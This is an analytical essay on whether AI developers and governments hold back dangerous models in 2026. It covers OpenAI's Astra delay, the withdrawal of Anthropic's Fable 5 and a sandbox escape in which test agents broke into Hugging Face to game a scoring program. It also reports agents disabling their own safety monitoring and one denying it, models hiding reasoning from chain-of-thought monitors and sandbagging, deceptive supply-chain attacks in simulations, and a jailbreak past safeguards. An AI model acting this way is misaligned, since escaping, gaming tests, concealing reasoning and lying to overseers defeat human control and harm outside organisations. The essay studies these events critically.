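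Test results are harder to interpret when the model recognises the test. OpenAI found cases where Astra reasoned about how OpenAI would grade or monitor it, and sometimes acted on that reasoning in a way that undermined the result. If a model suspects that an unguarded server is a trap, leaving it alone is weak evidence of how the model would treat a real one. Failures are more informative, so the 19% of runs in which Astra worked around a warning deserve as much attention as the zeros. They suggest that Astra still had some of Sol's tendency to bypass obstacles, at least when the stakes were low.

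Monitoring is supposed to make up for these gaps. Inside OpenAI, small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it's a false alarm, or they are expected to stop the work. An agent that can hack could do a lot in that hour. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches.

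The customer version stops suspicious activity automatically. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, while in the API the task ends. OpenAI warned that these stops would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

But Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without getting caught, and it could sometimes hide sabotage from the monitors. It still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

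This weakens the argument from layers, which assumes that training and monitoring fail independently. If they did, and training failed 1% of the time while monitoring missed 10% of those failures, only one task in 1,000 would go wrong unnoticed. But a model that has learned to pursue a goal improperly may also have learned to leave the evidence out of its reasoning, and monitoring would then fail when OpenAI needs it. OpenAI had seen Astra hide things mainly when asked to, so this was a worrying trend rather than an established behavior. OpenAI published the problem and released the model anyway, a mild version of what the deployment premise predicts.

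### Why did OpenAI slow down?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards for a Critical model even during development, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to that rule. The rule seems to have mattered, since OpenAI applied it when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, whereas with GPT-5.3-Codex it had interpreted an ambiguous requirement in its own favour.

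But the slowdown had started before the rule applied. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6. Earlier that week Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". *Path to Astra* also describes the two-week pause as following the July incident. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the timing suggests the incident started the slowdown and the Critical finding then extended it.

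If so, the case gives less reason to trust written thresholds than it first appears to. OpenAI may have needed a real break-in to act, and by then some of the harm the rules were meant to prevent had already happened.

OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had also recently left, as had Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had both led safety or alignment teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more researchers would leave if the company did not pause. Pressure from staff can restrain a company, but only if the staff are hard to replace and care about the risk.

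The Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, mentions lawmakers' efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. No public evidence shows that officials ordered the delay, although a company facing possible regulation has an obvious interest in looking responsible.

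OpenAI's financial interests could have favored either delaying Astra or shipping it on time. The company was preparing for an expected stock offering, and investors like a product that ships on time but would dislike another break-in. Albergotti (2026) argues in *OpenAI needs to hit pause* that "safety is the product", because OpenAI won't last long if what it builds is unreliable. The same incentive made companies cautious about browsing agents. Businesses won't give an agent access to their systems if it might attack someone, so fixing the problem was partly ordinary quality control.

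The incident and the framework together best explain the timing. The other pressures probably made the delay easier for OpenAI to accept, but nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

### Was four weeks enough?

It is easy to be cynical about how quickly OpenAI released Astra. The company announced that the model might be critically dangerous, confirmed that it was, and released it two days later. The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* added that the company "releases it anyway". Astra came out in the same week as new models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, and OpenAI presented it as better than Anthropic's best model. A longer pause would have hurt OpenAI's competitive position much more than this one did.

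Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign that could guide how companies handle such concerns. She argued that pacing means developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. On this view, four weeks could be enough and a year could be too short, depending on whether the safeguards could be built in that time.

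Toner's standard is the better one, but she was commenting in August, before OpenAI published its case for release. By that standard, the case is mixed. OpenAI had made large, measurable improvements to Astra's refusals and its respect for limits, and had greatly expanded its monitoring, but it hadn't fixed the decline in how well people could monitor the model. OpenAI was also poorly placed to decide that it needed more time, because it set the standard, ran most of the tests and judged the results, and its main rival had just announced that it saw no need for a similar pause.

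### After the launch

On September 28 the UK AI Security Institute published an evaluation in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, tampering with software that other programs depend on. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

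Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. This could make the result less worrying, since a model might do things in a simulation that it wouldn't do if it believed the situation was real. But Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, pointed out that Astra's reasoning was uncertain and that it also attacked targets it had described as real. The result doesn't refute the zeros OpenAI had relied on less than four weeks earlier, which came from different tests, but it does show that such figures can guarantee little.

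The same day, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI saying Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond its task. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

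This is a clearer case of withholding than the August pause. OpenAI gave up a planned release because of misalignment, on the eve of its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson rejects the idea that it was only a stunt, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. He credits OpenAI for the decision but thinks no private company should be making it.

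However, OpenAI's tests had caught the problem, and Carlsmith expects companies to hold back systems that visibly misbehave. Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up an improvement but kept its place in the market. The next day it launched dots, its always-on agents, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, the model that had attacked software projects in the institute's simulations.

In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one had then denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The two incidents involved GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI admitted that it didn't fully understand them, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms* (2026). This failure is more serious than most because OpenAI had justified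 Astra's release partly by its monitoring, and agents switched some of it off. However, OpenAI discovered the incidents and strengthened its protections.

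## When did governments hold models back?

In June, the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their launch, and it got OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, there was no public sign of an order from officials.

These two cases are best counted separately. They show that a government can stop the release of a valuable model even when rivals are close behind, which is one way the deployment premise could be false. They don't show that developers stop themselves, since Anthropic was already selling its models and OpenAI was about to. Listing them with Mythos Preview would make the companies look more restrained than they were.

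### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic got the order at 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national in any country use either model, including its own foreign employees. It couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave Anthropic no details. Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written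 code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, and withdrawing Fable 5 did very little for security. Anthropic had an interest in finding this, but it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a problem.

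A better argument for the order is that a jailbreak found within days suggests worse ones will follow. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. But this is true of every developer's models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) warned that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

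The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills, according to Lawfare. In a June 18 letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same capability and whether his department had tested them all against one standard.

Some people suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic, which had been in a legal fight with the Pentagon since February. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The administration's request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that a grudge was the only motive, though OpenAI was treated much more gently.

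### Is a model's answer an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. He cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

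The second ground covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner. A more basic problem is that export controls apply only to exports. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a prompt and gets an answer, but doesn't receive the weights or the code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that this kind of remote access to software isn't an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have it.

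The department's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could copy a model through distillation, so giving it access might amount to slowly handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument. When a company in the US shows software to a foreigner, the rules treat human-readable source code as an export but exclude the compiled version that a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that laborious reconstruction doesn't make compiled software an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one.

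Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Until they do, the department can threaten to impose similar controls again.

### What changed before the models returned

On June 26, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, while the public still couldn't use Fable 5. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, so this order makes sense if officials cared mostly about who had access. On June 30 he withdrew all the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing his department's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". Fable 5 returned on July 1.

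Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic reported that testers at the Commerce Department's AI centre had tried both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also promised to give officials more early access to its most capable models, warn them quickly about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for their tests. These promises were probably more important than the new classifier, which by Anthropic's own account blocked only routine defensive work.

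Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". On the day Lutnick withdrew the controls, the company asked for strong regulation that applied equally to all the leading developers.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only around 20 partners on June 26, after previewing it to the government for about a month. Altman had told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, which traces the idea of a phased release to talks with two White House offices. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger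 the launch but hadn't expected limits this severe. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model broadly the next day.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But OpenAI clearly didn't want a limited preview. Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it didn't believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against cyberattacks.

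However, OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release in the same post. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much. It hadn't managed to build a complete attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers, and OpenAI rated it below the Critical threshold, but the company said its tests couldn't capture every way people might use the model. OpenAI might therefore have staggered the launch slightly even without government involvement. But the administration approved individual customers, so the government was responsible for most of the 13-day restriction.

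### A voluntary framework that may work as a licence

Both interventions came before the government had a process for reviewing models. On June 2, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies 60 days to create one. The agencies had to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of these models could then choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days.

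The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, longer than a product cycle. The order states that it doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. He makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He writes that the steps together amount to a licence, although no single step created one. After June 12, every developer knew what could happen to a company that displeased the administration. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6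 two weeks later, the company agreed and waited for their approval before launching.

Others share Conner's view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that June's events had confirmed its author's earlier prediction of involuntary licensing. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, adds that the government can use its own purchasing to impose the licence that the order disclaims.

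The argument is convincing for GPT-5.6, because a company that had just watched the government take its main rival's best model off the market wasn't really free to refuse. The argument is harder to judge for later models because the administration says it finished the framework on August 1 but hasn't published it. "Licensing" may be too generous a word, since a company applying for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

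The non-profit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to find out what the framework contains, which companies take part and what legal authority it rests on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner lists other unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share them with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that the criteria for choosing which organisations get early access are also unpublished. The companies taking part can see the framework, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

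Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to stop a model, and says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to do this, with mandatory disclosure and court review. He worries that under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model's access to the European market, The Next Web reported that month. The Commission doesn't seem to have used this power yet. In early December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission was still only planning to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

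### Delaying one company or all of them

Suppose company A finishes a model ten days before company B finishes a similar one. If both have to wait 30 days, A still launches ten days ahead. If only A has to wait, B launches 20 days ahead. Under a shared delay, A loses a month of sales but keeps its lead, so it can no longer argue that waiting would lose it the market to B. This removes one of the main pressures behind the deployment premise. Companies would still be tempted to profit from a product whose risks fall on other people, so somebody still has to check whether the model is safe enough when the 30 days are over.

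"Up to 30 days" also lets officials hold some companies' models longer than others. If they take 30 days to examine company A's model and five to examine company B's, B gains 25 days on A. Companies would need to know how officials decide the length of each review to be confident that they won't lose their lead by cooperating.

In June and July, the administration held back one company's model at a time. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 while Fable 5 was unavailable, and Fable 5 returned to sale eight days before most customers could get GPT-5.6. Neither delay was long enough to do much lasting harm, but longer ones could be very damaging.

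Delaying one company's model can also give other developers bad incentives. Anthropic had publicised its models' hacking skills and let the US government test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet the model was still withdrawn for 19 days. Another developer might conclude that it should reveal less about what its models can do. It might also notice that reporting a flaw in a rival's safeguards can get the rival's product withdrawn. There is no good evidence that Amazon meant to harm a rival, and it sells Anthropic's models through its own cloud, but other companies may have less reason to want a competitor to succeed.

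Even a rule for all American developers would leave out their Chinese competitors. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the recent limits threaten to slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. This is a serious objection to long or open-ended delays, but a weaker one to a fixed wait of 30 days. If developers keep working during the wait, each model comes out a month later than it otherwise would, and the delays don't accumulate. The British AI Security Institute put Kimi K3 four to seven months behind the leading American models, so a one-month delay would use up only part of that lead.

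## Does keeping a model unreleased keep it from causing harm?

A 30-day wait before release keeps a model from customers, but the developer can still use it. Staff can use it on the company's own code, researchers can test it with real tools, and chosen partners can get early access. Outsiders can also gain access without permission or steal the weights. The best-documented failure involving an unreleased model began with a test.

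### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym puzzles to measure its models' hacking skills. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

Two models took part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a few staff used this model, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The company had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The second model was Sol, which had gone on general sale two days before the attack. Both ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted to measure their full capabilities.

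METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 puzzles, some of which may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the puzzles that agents discussed on the board were among these 198. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers without solving the puzzles, but they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked,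 whereas OpenAI had first said they were after the solutions. The attack couldn't have improved their scores, because the scoring program made no such check. Many agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their task but joined in anyway, though a few refused.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first announcement that the agents also used four accounts on four other services, two of them only to read data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers.

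METR's account has limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which they said were often unreliable. They also didn't examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings.

### Why the public version was safer

The publicly sold version of Sol was much better protected than the copies in the laboratory. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during ExploitGym.

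OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards for these tests, since a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because reading an agent's reasoning doesn't stop it from completing a test. OpenAI already monitored most of its staff's use of coding agents by reading the agents' reasoning, but it didn't do so for these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

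OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. OpenAI repaired the service, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on July 7.

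Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI began to trace the cause only after a July 19 alert about its own systems, where agents had gained control of part of the research infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on another internal model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. That model came from the same family as Astra, although OpenAI said its later training was different.

### Anthropic's tests

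The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 test runs and found three cases of Claude breaking into real organisations. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, among records its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious.

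All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

| Claude model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic hasn't yet studied this in depth |
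| Opus 4.7 | Took data from a company with a name like the fictional target's | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Stopped once it realised the company was real |

Anthropic said in July that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had false information about where it was. It later partly revised that view, writing that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 record to make the real internet more obvious, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's good behaviour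 may have been luck, since it continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record.

The later reading is more convincing because it is based on experiments as well as on what the models wrote about themselves. Anthropic also admitted that its checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. This matters to the public as well as to the vetted users of Mythos 5, because Fable 5, which is available to the public, is the same model with more safeguards.

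Outside testers can have the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

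### An agent that nobody had asked to hack

In all of these tests, somebody had told the agents to break into something, so the incidents may be a hazard of hacking exercises, one that better isolation would remove. The breach of an Australian government website is harder to explain this way.

On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describes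 the portal's contents as non-sensitive.

OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by August 12, during a review of billions of training and test runs. It emailed the Australian government on September 10, using a mailbox for tips from the public. That was 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable and criticised the delay and the way OpenAI reported the breach.

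### Uninvited users of Mythos Preview

Giving partners access creates a different risk, that unauthorized people will also gain access. In April, two weeks after Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum was also using it. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks.

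Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems, and said it had no sign that the activity went beyond those systems. It didn't confirm the group's full account, but the demonstration makes it likely that people outside the programme used the model.

A restricted programme gets harder to keep closed as more organisations join. If each of 50 organisations has an independent 1% chance of letting in an outsider, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. With 200 organisations, roughly the number Anthropic had by June, it is about 87%. Still, these users apparently used the model on somebody else's computers and didn't copy its weights. Anthropic could therefore cut off their access once it found them, but it couldn't do that to someone who had stolen the weights.

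### Faster research, less outside scrutiny

A developer that withholds a model from customers can still benefit from it. In the spring of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical claim about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding while the public had no access. If such models speed up development of their successors, withholding one may increase the developer's lead, because rivals can't use it and the computers that would have served customers are free for research.

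Outsiders also have fewer chances to find problems with a withheld model, and mostly depend on its developer to tell them. Nolan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

Nine days later OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing misalignment, along with six incident reports. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, the incidents happened during training and testing and involved unreleased models. The scheme is an improvement, but OpenAI still decides what to report.

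A developer can withhold a model and still publish information about it. Anthropic published a long system card for Mythos Preview, and METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 13 cases from it. Many released models have less public documentation.

### Is internal use easier to stop?

The best argument for keeping a model inside the company is that fewer people can use it and the developer can switch it off. OpenAI's experience with the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture supports this. In a post quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI wrote that the model had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. Because internal use was limited and monitored, OpenAI could pause access, write new tests, improve the safeguards and restore access. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions,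 and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

OpenAI stopped all work on the family of models responsible for the Hugging Face attack within three days of linking them to it, and locked away the weights. No developer could do that with an open-weight model, and it would be difficult with one that millions of customers relied on.

A developer can only stop harmful activity it notices, and OpenAI noticed late. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling much larger parts of the company's systems in under 13 hours, and OpenAI took another week to find out. The number of people with access to a model is also a poor measure of exposure. Only a few employees used the internal research model, but the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents across several models.

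To cover this gap, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For models of Astra's class, it requires monitoring whenever they use tools. Before the incident, Forlini reported, OpenAI had closely monitored only what it considered its highest-risk work. Anthropic also made changes and paused some of the riskier training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

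These rules address the right problem, but they depend on monitors that can fail. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Another system, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

### What counts as deployed

Carlsmith counts a system as deployed once it leaves testing and gains real-world influence. By this definition, Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before announcing that it wouldn't release the model to the public. OpenAI also deployed the model that disproved the Erdős conjecture, and deployed it again after seeing it misbehave. The research model behind the Hugging Face attack is more unusual because it gained real-world influence by getting out of a test, without anyone deciding to give it any.

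This makes the deployment premise easier to satisfy, because the developer's own staff are often the first to find a flawed system useful, and the company can use it internally without releasing it to any customers. The Hugging Face attack also suggests that Carlsmith's argument starts slightly too late, because a model can do damage while its developer is still gathering evidence to decide whether to deploy it.

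Withholding a model still does a lot to prevent misuse, but it reduces the risk from misalignment only to the extent that the developer also limits what the model can access from inside the developer's own systems.

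## Does one developer's restraint limit risk when competitors ship the same capability?

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days after Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public. British government testers found the two models about equally good at hacking. Whether Anthropic's restriction still reduced risk after that depends on which danger it was meant to prevent and on what exactly OpenAI put on sale.

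### How much time withholding buys

Suppose a developer finishes a dangerous model and keeps it private, and three rivals can release equivalents 16, 60 and 200 days later. If they all release as soon as they can, the first developer's restraint delays public access to the capability by 16 days. Withholding the model for another year would not extend that delay, because anyone who wants the capability can get it from the first rival.

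If the rival that would release the capability in 16 days also holds back, the public waits 60 days, until a second rival releases it. If the second rival holds back too, the wait is 200 days. The second rival's restraint adds those 140 days only if the first rival also waits, because otherwise the capability is already public. Restraint is therefore more worthwhile for each company when the others join in.

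It is hard to get every competitor to hold back. If each rival has a 90% chance of holding back and they decide independently, there is a 90% chance that the wait for a competing release exceeds 16 days, an 81% chance that it exceeds 60 days and a 73% chance that it exceeds 200 days. Under the same assumptions, the chance that five developers all hold back is 0.9^5, or 59%.

This model assumes that rivals' release dates are fixed, but the first developer can affect them. Announcing a breakthrough shows rivals that it is possible, which may speed them up. Keeping the AI system private prevents rivals from training on its answers, which may slow them down. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

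### Why somebody usually releases

The 90% figure is arbitrary, but a more principled model gives a similar result. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N agents who could each take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. The action's true value, V\*, is negative if it does more harm than good. Each agent estimates V\* with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one agent acts is 1 − F(−V\*)^N.

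Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent would wrongly act 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. The most optimistic agent decides for the group, even though every agent in this model wants what is best for everyone and their estimates are right on average.

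AI developers profit from releasing, so they will release more often than the model predicts. But they also run similar tests and read each other's results, so their errors aren't independent, which makes the problem smaller. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a wrong release would fall back to 16%. The model also assumes that the value of the action doesn't depend on who takes it. This assumption fits AI poorly, because one developer may release a system with strong safeguards and another an equally capable one with none.

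Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents in this position demand stronger evidence before acting. In a version of the model where the true value also varies randomly around zero, two agents do best if each acts only when its estimate exceeds 0.54, and four agents do best with a threshold of 1. A developer that thinks a release looks mildly beneficial should therefore ask why others who could have released something similar haven't. This question becomes much less relevant once somebody has released it.

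A simpler remedy is to let one party decide for everybody. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though not that person's own mistakes. They prefer deferring to laws and other institutions. Letting any one of several parties veto an action can cause the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic party then decides and the group turns down too many good ideas.

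*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting alone has often turned out well, and notes that even the people who proposed the curse concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. GPT-2 fits this objection, since others released larger models while OpenAI was still waiting, with no visible disaster. However, a good record with mild dangers is weak evidence about severe ones. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse affects agents who ignore it, and that rational agents will adjust for it. That seems right in theory, but a company with investors to satisfy may find the adjustment hard.

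### What a race does to precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops the assumption that everybody means well. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

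Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each one chooses a safety level of µ/(en), or complete safety if that number is above 1. The risk of disaster is 1 minus that safety level. The table gives the risk for µ = 1, where a team can gain as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

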